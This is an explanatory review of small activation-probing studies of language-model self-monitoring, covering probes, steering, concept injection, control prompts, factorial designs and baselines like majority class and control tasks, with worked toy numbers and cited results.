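# Small activation-probing studies of self-monitoring in language models: controls, baselines, prompts and sample size

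## What a self-monitoring study tries to measure

Activation-probing studies of self-monitoring test whether a language model's statements about itself are related to what happens inside it. For example, a chat assistant asked how it reached an answer may reply that it felt unsure or that it weighed two options. To test such statements, the experimenter records or changes the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, called activations, and compares them with the model's statements. These studies attract interest largely because reliable self-reports would give people an easy way to check on these systems. The experiments can be very small. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) used just two prompts, run ten times each, to derive a measure that separates self-examination from plain description in the model's activations.

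### The numbers inside a model

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector. Real vectors are long (5,120 numbers in OLMo 3 32B, an open model that comes up again below), so take a toy model whose vectors have two, and suppose that the token "dog" starts as (1, 0). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 64 of them in OLMo 3 32B, and each layer adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. Another part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

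$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its share. If attention adds (0.5, 1) and the MLP adds (−0.5, 1), "dog" leaves the layer as (1, 2). This running vector is the residual stream. "Activations" is the general name for the numbers that the model computes at each layer and each token.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary were just "yes" and "no", a logit of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" would mean a 73% chance of "yes".

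A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt was about the model or about a lake. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, which gives score = w·h + b. Suppose a positive score means "about the model". With w = (0.5, 1), b = −1 and h = (1, 2), the score is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe predicts that the prompt was about the model.

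A researcher can also find a direction without training anything, by averaging the activations from each group of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. If prompts about the model average (2, 3) and prompts about lakes average (−1, −1), the difference of means is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation (1, 2) onto this direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which measures how far the activation lies along it. The researcher can then use the direction as a steering vector by scaling it and adding it to the activations while the model runs. At strength 5, (1, 2) becomes (4, 6), and every later layer computes from the altered activations.

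A successful probe does not show that the model itself uses the information, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model. Belinkov (2021) stresses this limitation in *Probing Classifiers*, and it matters a great deal for studies of self-monitoring. Steering does test for causes, but a steering vector can shift several features at once, and Barez and colleagues warn against treating a change in behaviour as an explanation of the mechanism.

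### Self-reference, self-report and self-monitoring

Self-reference is a property of text that is about the model, whatever the model does internally with that text. A self-report is a model's output about its own state, given as free text, a fixed choice or a number. Self-monitoring is the model's use of information about its own current processing, beyond what the text alone provides. People easily confuse the three because a prompt about the model tends to produce statements about its state, and those statements sound as if the model had inspected itself.

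One of Dadfar's runs shows that self-reference and self-report can occur without any sign of self-monitoring. Dadfar asked Llama 70B, a model from Meta, to examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?". Early in its output, the model wrote "I notice a brief pause in my processing" and gave the pause a name. The prompt is about the model, and the answer makes a claim about the model's state. But the model sends every token through the same 80 layers, so it is hard to say what a pause would be. The sentence could come entirely from human writing, in which people often hesitate before a difficult question.

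Even a true statement by a model about itself is weak evidence that it is monitoring its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to. The model could keep giving this description even if someone altered its activations.

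A model can monitor itself without mentioning itself. If it hedged because an internal signal of unfamiliarity was high, it would be using information about its own processing. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) draws on the psychologists Nelson and Narens, who separated monitoring, a higher-level representation of a lower-level process, from control, the influence of that higher level on behaviour. Because self-monitoring here means using information about one's own processing, it requires at least a little control, and a representation that changed nothing downstream would not count.

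The word "current" also excludes retrieving stored facts about oneself, since that involves no monitoring of present processing. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on choices made for 100 imaginary agents (between condos, refrigerators, vacations and so on), with randomly drawn weights on five attributes for each agent. The weights never appeared in the training text, and nobody could guess them from the question. Yet the model's statements of how much each attribute counted correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. But the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieved much as a person recalls a blood type.

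### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. Privileged access requires that a correct self-report depend on internal states and that nobody could work it out from the input alone. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour.

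A model can look over its own text and correctly report that its temperature, the setting that makes its choice of tokens more or less random, is high without reading an internal setting, because it may be able to infer the temperature from the text. Song and colleagues found that a different model, given the same prompt and text, could infer the temperature just as well, so a correct report isn't enough to show self-monitoring.

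Researchers disagree about which observer a model must outdo for its access to itself to count as privileged. Singh and colleagues compare the model with a predictor that has only the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's behavioural data. Song and colleagues require an advantage over any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The choice of observer can change whether access counts as privileged. For example, an observer who sees one conversation cannot determine the weights in Plunkett's study, but one who can sample many of the model's choices can estimate them by regression, as the experimenters did. After reviewing results on both sides, Barez and colleagues judge privileged access possible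 for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

Second-order computation requires a model's self-report to come from a representation of another of its internal representations. Depending on hidden states is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on them. For example, a model uses its hidden states to label a film review as negative, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to reflection in programming languages, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them.

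Their main example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm (length) of an activation passes a threshold. In the toy example, the normal activation (1, 2) has a norm of about 2.2, and the steered activation (4, 6) has a norm of about 7.2. With a threshold of 5, the rule makes no mistakes, since it prints the sentence only on the steered run. It also has privileged access, because the text is identical in both runs. But it only responds to a number, much as a bimetallic strip bends with the temperature.

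Other runs would show that the rule tracks only the norm. If a strange prompt produces the activation (3, 5) without any steering, the norm is 5.8 and the rule falsely reports an alteration. Steering the original activation the opposite way, to (−2, −2), gives a norm of 2.8, so the rule misses a real alteration. A system that handled both cases correctly would be tracking more than the norm. Singh and colleagues would also look for a signal that generalises across kinds of abnormality and that the model uses, for example to hedge, though they think even this evidence could be overturned. They offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers do not agree on what makes one state a representation of another.

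### Functional definitions, and where the two camps differ

Other researchers define introspection by what the system can do. Lindsey says a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, which Lindsey calls grounding. That dependence must run inside the model (internality), so a model does not qualify if it infers from its own odd replies that someone has jailbroken it. Finally, the description must derive from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model registers the fact about its state before or while reporting it. To illustrate the last criterion, Lindsey describes someone pushing a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and the push supplies the final word, so the answer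 is correct even though the model did not recognize its own state.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts these four criteria and ties each to a test or an analysis. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues instead want a definition that requires privileged self-access, not just a causal link between a model's state and its report.

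The disagreement is over metacognitive representation, which sounds a lot like second-order computation. Lindsey argues for it only indirectly. The argument is that if, after an injection, a model answers "yes" to a question about unexpected thoughts, and it answers "no" on control runs, it must somewhere have represented the recognition that something was unusual, because a push towards a concept does not by itself produce a "yes". The norm rule is a counterexample to that inference because it produces a "yes" in response to an unusual state without representing the state as a state.

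The two camps can disagree about this without disputing any reported figures. Lindsey reports that the best models detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials, and acknowledges that the mechanism may be shallow and narrowly specialised. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally, but object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" invites. They have the better case on that point, because a yes-or-no answer cannot rule out something like the norm rule. However, *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) relays the argument that behavioural evidence may be fundamentally unable to establish second-order computation. If so, a study that only collects answers would fail Singh and colleagues' standard however well the model performed.

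### Three basic designs

In a study with contrasting prompts, the researcher writes some prompts about the model and others about something else, then looks for a direction or a probe that separates the two sets of activations. Dadfar had Llama 3.1 8B write about its own processing, with an instruction to report any "glints", and about a sunrise in which light glints off a lake. To hold the word fixed, Dadfar took the last-layer activation wherever "glint" appeared. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.96 within the self-examining texts, 0.97 within the lake texts and 0.53 between the two groups. Dadfar normalised the difference between the two groups' means and called it the "introspection direction". But the self-examination prompt defines a glint as a moment of recognition or activation, while a glint on the lake is a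 flash of light. Any model that tracks context should represent these two meanings differently, so the contrast alone is evidence about self-reference at most.

One way to study self-monitoring is to compare a model's self-reports with its activations. Dadfar had the larger Llama 3.1 70B produce 1,000 numbered observations of its processing in one output, inventing vocabulary as it went, and then correlated word counts with activation statistics across 50 runs. Runs with more "loop" words had higher autocorrelation, meaning that the activation norm at one token better predicted the norm at the next (r = 0.44). In descriptive texts on topics such as roller coasters and feedback systems, the correlation was 0.05. This design does include a self-report, but the text itself may affect both measurements. Output that has started to repeat itself could contain more "loop" words and also produce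 steadier activations, even if the model isn't monitoring itself.

The third design plants a known state in the model and asks about it. Lindsey's concept injection works this way, and so does a test by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations at every token of one sentence, and asked which sentence was altered. The change was

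$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, r\, \hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ has length 1 and $r$ is the typical norm at that layer, so a strength of α = 4 adds a vector four times as long as an ordinary activation. The model's answer was whichever digit from 1 to 9 had the highest logit, and chance was one in nine, or 11.1%. On the same trials, a linear probe predicted the altered sentence from the activations at the last token. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model was at chance. In the released base model the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe reached 37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. The trace of an injection is thus present long before the model reports it, and picking it up may not take much. The advantage of planting is that the experimenter knows the right answer and the text never changes,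 which secures privileged access by construction. In exchange, the model is in a condition that it would not meet in ordinary use.

### The choices every study makes

Whatever the design, someone has to settle on the prompts, the controls, the measure, the baseline, the size of the sample and what to repeat. Belinkov makes the point about baselines with an invented probe score of 87.8: without something to compare it to, nobody can say whether that is high or low. Two of the experiments above made the choices like this:

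| Choice | Dadfar, "glint" direction | Rubin and colleagues, altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One self-examining, one descriptive | Nine sentences drawn from a pool of 100 |
| Control | The same word in a lake scene | The same text with a different sentence altered |
| Measure | Cosine similarity of activations | Accuracy of the probe and of the model's answer |
| Baseline | Similarity within each group | Chance, shuffled labels, untrained networks |
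| Sample | Ten outputs per prompt | 288 labelled trials to train each probe |
| Repetition | A transfer test on 40 new prompts | Three data seeds, eight training stages |

Any of these can change the results, and so can technical settings. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 at the same strength, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Dadfar's transfer test compared new introspective prompts with ordinary ones along the "glint" direction, using Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Cohen's d was 8.87 with five prompts in each group and 4.27 with twenty.

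## Control prompts that isolate self-reference and self-monitoring

When a researcher subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, the result contains every difference between the two prompts, including those the researcher never thought about. In the toy model with two-number vectors, suppose that "I am a language model" differs from "The lake is calm" in three ways: the first person adds (1, 0) to the activation, the topic of AI adds (0, 3), and self-reference adds (0.5, 0.5). The total difference is then (1.5, 3.5), and most of it comes from the topic. A linear probe could separate many such pairs perfectly using the second number alone, even if self-reference added nothing.

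A control prompt deals with this by sharing a feature with the test prompt, so that the feature drops out of the subtraction. If the control were "That is a language model", the topic would add (0, 3) to both activations and cancel, leaving (1.5, 0.5). Features in a real model do not add up this neatly, but the logic is the same. Seven of them usually need matching:

| Feature | Why a mismatch matters | A way to match it |
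|---|---|---|
| Grammatical person | "I" and "it" are different tokens, so their vectors differ from the start | Compare "I am a language model" with "I am a pastry chef" |
| Topic | Words about AI bring in knowledge about AI | Keep AI in both prompts and change whom the text is about |
| Word frequency | A model may process rare tokens differently from common ones | Pick words with similar counts in a large body of text |
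| Length | A longer prompt gives attention more tokens to spread over | Match the number of tokens, not just words |
| Token position | Activations vary with the place in the prompt | Read both prompts at the same position and on the same word |
| Sentence type | A question calls for an answer, a fragment for its next word | Pair questions with questions |
| Task demanded | A request to reflect produces different output from a request to describe | Ask for the same kind of answer in the same format |

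Matching a control prompt to a self-referential prompt on one feature can create a difference in another. "I am a pastry chef" matches in grammatical person, but it is false when a language model writes it, so the two prompts differ in whether they are true.

### Four prompt pairs on Gemma 3 4B

A pilot study from February 2026 shows how much a loose control can leave uncontrolled. It tested whether some layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, matter more for text about the model than for other text. The experimenters used ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what changes. In each of the 34 layers, they replaced the output of the MLP with either zeros or its average over other texts. Four prompt pairs (eight prompts), two kinds of ablation and 34 layers made 544 runs, which took about 70 minutes.

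To measure the damage, they compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after each ablation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here P(i) is the probability of token i in the intact model and Q(i) is its probability after the ablation. If the two sets of probabilities are the same, the divergence is 0. Suppose that on the self-referential prompt the intact model gives "yes" 73% and "no" 27%, and an ablation changes both to 50%. The divergence is 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.5), or about 0.11. If the same ablation on the control prompt moves "yes" only from 73% to 65%, the divergence is about 0.01. The pilot's score for a layer is the self-referential divergence minus the control divergence, here 0.10. A high score means the layer matters more for the self-referential prompt than for the control.

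| Test prompt | Control prompt | Peak score | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was trained by Google using" | "The bridge was built by engineers using" | 12.84 (layer 6) | Person, topic, a company's name, length |
| "I am a large language model, and I" | "The weather today is nice, and I" | 6.60 (layer 7) | Topic, word frequency, opening pronoun, length |
| "As an AI assistant, I cannot" | "As a professional chef, I cannot" | 1.52 (layer 3) | Occupation, and the link between "AI assistant" and refusals |
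| "I don't actually have feelings, but I" | "I don't actually have siblings, but I" | 1.06 (layer 33) | One word |

The two badly matched pairs have by far the highest peaks. With four pairs this could be an accident, but we would also expect it if the mismatches produced the scores. Ablating layer 6 gave a divergence of 14.10 for the Google sentence and 1.26 for the bridge sentence. Assuming the formula uses natural logarithms, a divergence of 14.10 results when the model is certain of one token and the ablation cuts that token's probability to less than one in a million. The ablation therefore changed the Google prediction much more than the bridge prediction. But as the experimenters themselves point out, this may be because layer 6 helps to retrieve facts about Google and AI training, which the bridge sentence does not need.

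Word frequency is a problem in the weather pair because "large language model" is a rarer phrase than "weather today". When the experimenters replaced the MLP's output at layer 0 with its average, the score for this pair was 15.65, higher than any peak in the table. They left layer 0 out of their main candidates because disabling it disrupts everything and because they suspected that the rarer tokens had inflated the score.

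The feelings pair has the opposite fault. Both sentences are about the speaker, so they don't differ in self-reference, the feature under study. The pair contrasts feelings with family, and its low score isn't evidence against special processing of self-reference. The experimenters labelled this their metacognition test, but neither sentence requires the model to monitor anything. The other three pairs don't require monitoring either.

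LessWrong, the forum where the experimenters submitted the study, automatically rejected it under a rule against posts written by an AI model or relying heavily on one. The numbers have therefore had no visible scrutiny and should not count as a finding, though the rejection has no bearing on whether they are correct. The pilot is more useful as an example of a clear design with openly stated limits. The experimenters admit that they tested one model, ablated only MLPs, ran no significance tests and used imperfect controls, and that the recurrence of layers 5, 6 and 8 across experiments could be partly due to chance. They also name the control they would add next, "It is a large language model, and it", which keeps the topic but changes the grammatical person.

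### Adding categories of prompt

A separate exploratory study, also posted on LessWrong, included third-person prompts from the start. Its author compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompts fell into four categories: self-referent (such as "Who are you?"), neutral (such as "What is photosynthesis?"), third-person, and "confounder" prompts that used "I" and implied a reply using "you". The author ran 30 prompts on Mistral and Llama, but only 20 on Qwen because of crashes.

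The measure was the entropy of attention. At each token, attention assigns weights to the tokens so far, and the weights sum to 1. The entropy is H = −Σ a ln a, where a is each weight in turn. Four equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17, so low entropy means focused attention. The author averaged this over the attention heads in each layer l and computed

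$$\text{RFC}(l) = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{self}}(l)}{H_{\text{neutral}}(l)}.$$

A positive value means that attention is more focused on self-referent prompts than on neutral ones. Subtracting the original model's value from the tuned model's gives the change from instruction tuning, which averaged −0.093 in Mistral, −0.023 in Llama and +0.048 in Qwen. The author suggests that English-heavy training leads tuned models to treat questions about themselves more like factual questions, whereas Chinese, which often omits pronouns, may encourage models to treat the two separately. Although Qwen's mean rose, the value rose clearly in only 21.4% of its layers, fell clearly in 28.6% and hardly changed in the rest.

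If the words "I" and "you" drove the self-referent pattern, confounder prompts should have given similar results to self-referent ones. In the tuned Mistral, they tracked the third-person prompts instead, while self-referent prompts tracked the neutral ones. This is some evidence that pronouns alone do not explain the pattern, although the author's second index, which compared confounder and self-referent prompts, showed less obvious effects.

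Prompt length is still a problem. Perfectly even attention has an entropy of 1.39 over four tokens and 2.08 over eight. A four-token question about the model and an eight-token factual question would therefore give an RFC of 0.33 even if the model treated them the same way, and that is far larger than any of the mean changes. Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts removes some of this error but may not remove all of it. The author lists prompts with controlled token positions as a next step.

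### Two hundred pairs for each contrast

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, built 200 prompt pairs for each of six supposed internal states, such as awareness of being evaluated and self-assessed capability. Each pair puts two framings before the same question. For evaluation awareness, one framing is "Your answer will be scored for correctness" and the other is "A friend is asking you this casually". For capability, one framing describes the model as "a mathematical expert with years of experience" and the other as "a small model that often makes mistakes".

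They matched the prompts by three rules. Paired prompts could differ only in self-referential context, the question and its expected answer had to be identical, and the framing could change how the model perceives its role but not the content of the task. The questions came from standard tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. This controls topic and difficulty much better than the Gemma pilot did, and the framings I quoted above also have the same number of words.

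Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on the activation at the prompt's last token. Average accuracy at the best layer rose from 63% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion and almost 100% at 30 billion. But the labels follow directly from the words of the framing, and the framings are fixed sentences that recur across the questions, so a probe that detects "scored for correctness" or "a friend" would do just as well as one that detects awareness of evaluation. In the 30-billion model, accuracy at layer 0 was already 100% for computational effort, 99% for evaluation awareness and 95% for perceived risk. At that point the model has applied attention only once, which is enough to carry the framing's words to the last token and recognise a sentence, but leaves little room for self-monitoring.

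Li and colleagues tested for shortcuts by applying the trained probes to a new set of factual questions. Accuracy was 94% in the 14-billion-parameter model and 80% in the 30-billion-parameter one. They reused the same framing templates, so the test doesn't show whether the probes also work on new wordings. A better test would train the probe on some wordings of each framing and test it on others. The study may also have used fewer examples than it appears to. Every accuracy listed for the two largest models is a multiple of one seventh, which would fit a test set of seven prompts better than the 80 expected from a fifth of 400.

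The framings also differ in ways the matching rules don't control for. Most positive framings are formal ("Explain to a PhD researcher"), while most negative ones are casual ("Explain to a 5-year-old"). When Li and colleagues took the average activation difference for each of the six states, a single component accounted for 68–97% of the variance. They interpret this component as a signal that someone has modified the prompt. But both prompts in a pair carry a framing, so such a signal should mostly cancel out, and formality seems at least as good an explanation.

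The computational-effort prompts break a rule more directly, because "Give only the final answer" and "Show all your reasoning" require different outputs. Steering the 30-billion-parameter model along this direction cut its average answer from 686 to 491 words, so the direction affects behaviour, but the simplest interpretation is that it represents an instruction to be brief.

### Crossing person with topic

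A study can also use several controls, each aimed at a different explanation. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to "focus on any focus itself" and then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. One control had the same step-by-step structure but was about the Roman empire. A second asked for ideas about consciousness without the self-reference. A third asked only the final question. Across 50 trials per condition, six of the seven models reported experience in 66–100% of trials after the self-referential prompt and almost never after the controls.

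In those six models, structure and topic therefore can't explain the result on their own. But the self-referential prompt also includes instructions to stay with "the present state" and avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", which the controls lack. A standard denial of experience is close to an abstract explanation, so these instructions could account for part of the gap. The seventh model, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in 100% of trials with the self-referential prompt, 100% of trials without any induction and 82% of trials about Rome, which shows why a control without any induction is worth including.

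A factorial design varies two features separately and tests every combination. Suppose a researcher crosses grammatical person with topic and measures the average projection of the activations onto some direction at the final word, "can". All four sentences are in the assistant's turn, because in the user's turn "I am a language model" would describe the user. The third-person sentences use a name to avoid choosing between "it" and "she". The numbers are invented.

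| | Language model | Pastry chef | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a …, and I can" | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| "Robin is a …, and Robin can" | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

A study with only two prompts, "I am a language model" and "Robin is a pastry chef", would report a gap of 5.5. The bottom row shows that the topic alone is worth 3.0, and the right-hand sentences show that the first person alone is worth 1.5. If the two effects simply added up, the first cell would be 3.5 + 3.0 + 1.5 = 8.0. It is 9.0, so 1.0 is left over for the combination. The difference of differences gives the same figure directly:

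$$(9.0 - 5.0) - (6.5 - 3.5) = 1.0$$

Less than a fifth of the original gap is specific to first-person text about a language model, and even that depends on measuring the effect as a difference in scores. As a ratio, the effect slightly reverses, because changing the topic multiplies the score by 1.80 in the first person and by 1.86 in the third. The researcher has to choose the scale before seeing the data. This choice matters a lot for measures like KL divergence, where one prompt can score ten times as high as another.

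The remaining 1.0 could also arise because "I am a language model" is a familiar sentence, which AI assistants write often, or because it is true of the model reading it. One way to separate these explanations is to give both Gemma and Llama the sentences "I am a model made by Google" and "I am a model made by Meta", since which sentence is true depends on the model.

The difference of differences could well be zero. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several people or things in a conversation, found that self-descriptions by the user or assistant produced mostly the same representations as descriptions of third parties. Probes detected the traits in the same places and showed no sign of a special role for the self.

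Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a two-by-two behavioural experiment. They asked six models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, and correlated the predictions with measured rates. The final question was about either the model itself or AI assistants in general. The description before it either addressed the model as "you" or used the third person. Both versions of the description gave the same facts in the same order, and their lengths were within 15% of each other.

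| Description | Question about itself | Question about AI assistants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 0.11 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Third person | 0.07 | 0.06 | +0.01 |

In the top row, models appear to predict their own behaviour better when the question is not about them (p = 0.03), but the bottom row shows no such effect. The difference of differences is −0.09, and Blandfort and Pawar give no confidence interval for it. The bottom row is a weak test because both correlations are near zero, which leaves little room for a gap. But when the models also saw the exact test questions, the third-person versions scored 0.37 and 0.38, so weak prompts alone do not seem to explain the lack of a difference.

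Their answers also show that changing whom a question is about can change the task. With the second-person description, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI assistants. Models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked "would you", but they estimated a frequency when asked about assistants in general. A probe trained on activations from these two conditions might well learn to separate policies from estimates.

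### From self-reference to self-monitoring

Even a reliable difference of differences would be evidence only of self-reference, because none of the four sentences requires the model to use information about its current processing. The wording of each prompt determines its cell, and a model can infer that a text describes a language model the same way it infers that Robin is a chef.

To get closer to self-monitoring, the text has to stay the same while the request changes. Suppose that a model receives a passage of nine numbered sentences with one of these requests:

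- "Report which sentence your own processing found least predictable."
- "Report which sentence in this passage is least predictable."

Both requests have nine words, require a comparison of all nine sentences, and call for a single digit. The request has to come before the passage because each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. If the request came afterward, the activations on the passage would be identical in both conditions. The two versions of the request also need the same number of tokens so that the passage starts at the same position. Lindsey used a similar arrangement in another experiment, telling the model to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. The written sentence was the same either way, and Lindsey compared the activations on it with the vector for that word.

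The researcher can check the answers against the model's next-token probabilities, which show which sentence it predicted worst. Suppose the model answers correctly for 46 of 100 passages when asked about its processing and for 44 when asked about the text. Both scores are well above the 11 expected by chance, but asking about processing added only two correct answers, so the model could be picking out odd sentences by reading them. The most informative passages are those in which the sentence that looks odd is not the one the model predicted worst.

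Comparing activations requires a further control, because attention can carry the words "your own processing" into every token of the passage, and a probe may tell the two conditions apart just by detecting those words. A third request, "Report which sentence another model's processing found least predictable", keeps the same vocabulary and form of answer and changes only whose processing is being reported. If the activations look the same under this request as under the first, the probe has detected a response to language about processing.

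*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's concept injection on two large open models and added a third-person question, asking an injected model whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, the model answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so injection at those layers seems to produce a "yes" to this style of question, whoever the question is about. For their later experiments, Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on layers and injection strengths at which the model rarely answered yes about the other model.

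## Baselines that show what a probe can learn without self-monitoring

A baseline is a score that someone could reach without the ability under study. Suppose a model reads 200 quiz questions and predicts, before answering each one, whether it will get it right. It answers half of them correctly, and 82% of its predictions are correct. A linear probe trained on its activations is also right 82% of the time. The invented scores below show how much the interpretation of 82% depends on the baseline.

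| Baseline | Score | What a higher score rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 50% | Giving the same answer every time | Any cue in the questions |
| Shuffled labels | 51% | Memorizing single examples | Any real pattern, such as topic |
| Untrained network | 60% | Cues that survive random weights, such as particular words | Anything the model learned about language |
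| Input-only predictor | 79% | Cues in the words themselves | Cues that take more skill to read |
| Outside observer | 81% | Inference from the text by a capable reader | Access to internal states without second-order computation |

The forecasts easily beat the untrained network, but they beat the outside observer on only two questions out of 200. Questions about obscure places are hard for most models, and anyone who reads the question can see that the place is obscure. Shuffled labels and untrained networks check only the probe, while the other baselines also apply to the model's own reports.

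### The majority class

A predictor that always gives the most common label is right as often as that label occurs. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, always predicting a correct answer is 90% accurate. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a linear probe on GPT-2 to judge whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The probe was right 81.2% of the time, only 2.9 percentage points more than the 78.3% from always giving the more common answer.

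One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. A probe that always gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question then scores 50%, however uneven the classes are. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) labelled computer code by the number of brackets open at each point. Only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred in 2,000 chunks of code, and some of those were rare. Ordinary and balanced accuracy differed by as much as 55 percentage points.

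A predictor that beats the majority class must be responding to something in its input, but it could be responding to almost anything.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn labels that have no connection to how the model organizes its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might get tag 17 in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. This is a control task, and the gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

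$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multi-layer perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe can memorize random tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly reduced the selectivity of these larger probes on the same task.

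Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily identify which word is present from the first layer, which may explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

Studies of self-monitoring usually label whole prompts, and Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply control tasks beyond single words. If every prompt is different, shuffling the labels across prompts and retraining the probe will not show whether the original probe relied on a shortcut. Nothing the retrained probe memorizes will help it with the new prompts it is tested on, so it will score about 50% either way.

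The shuffle has to keep the same label on every occurrence of anything the probe might be memorizing. Suppose a study pairs each of ten framing sentences with 40 questions, and five of the sentences stand for each of two supposed internal states. A probe reaches 96% on questions it has not seen. If the researcher shuffles the labels of all 400 prompts individually, the control score is about 50% and selectivity is 46 points. If the researcher instead gives each framing sentence one random label across all 40 questions, a probe that recognizes the sentences might reach 94%, which reduces selectivity to 2 points. The 96% could then be due entirely to recognizing ten sentences. There are 252 ways to divide ten sentences into two labeled groups of five, so the researcher can average the control score over many of them.

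Relying on a single shuffle is risky because a probe that guesses on 20 balanced test prompts will score 70% or more about one time in 17. Ten shuffles with three random seeds each would give 30 control scores, enough to see how well a control probe can do by luck.

### Does a control task measure the probe or the activations?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan object that the score on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. They repeated the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, once with its trained weights and once with random ones. They tested two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains a string of artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the tag.

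| Method | Weights | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trained | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Linear probe | Random | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Trained | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Random | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Prompting | Trained | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| Prompting | Random | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.5 |

How well a method learns random tags depends on the network as well as the probe's capacity. The linear probe's control score fell from 48.8% to 35.8% when the weights were random, and the score for prompting fell much further. Which method looks best also depends on the baseline. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which suggests that it memorizes a lot. But with random weights it barely beats the majority class, at 12.6%, which suggests that it learns very little on its own.

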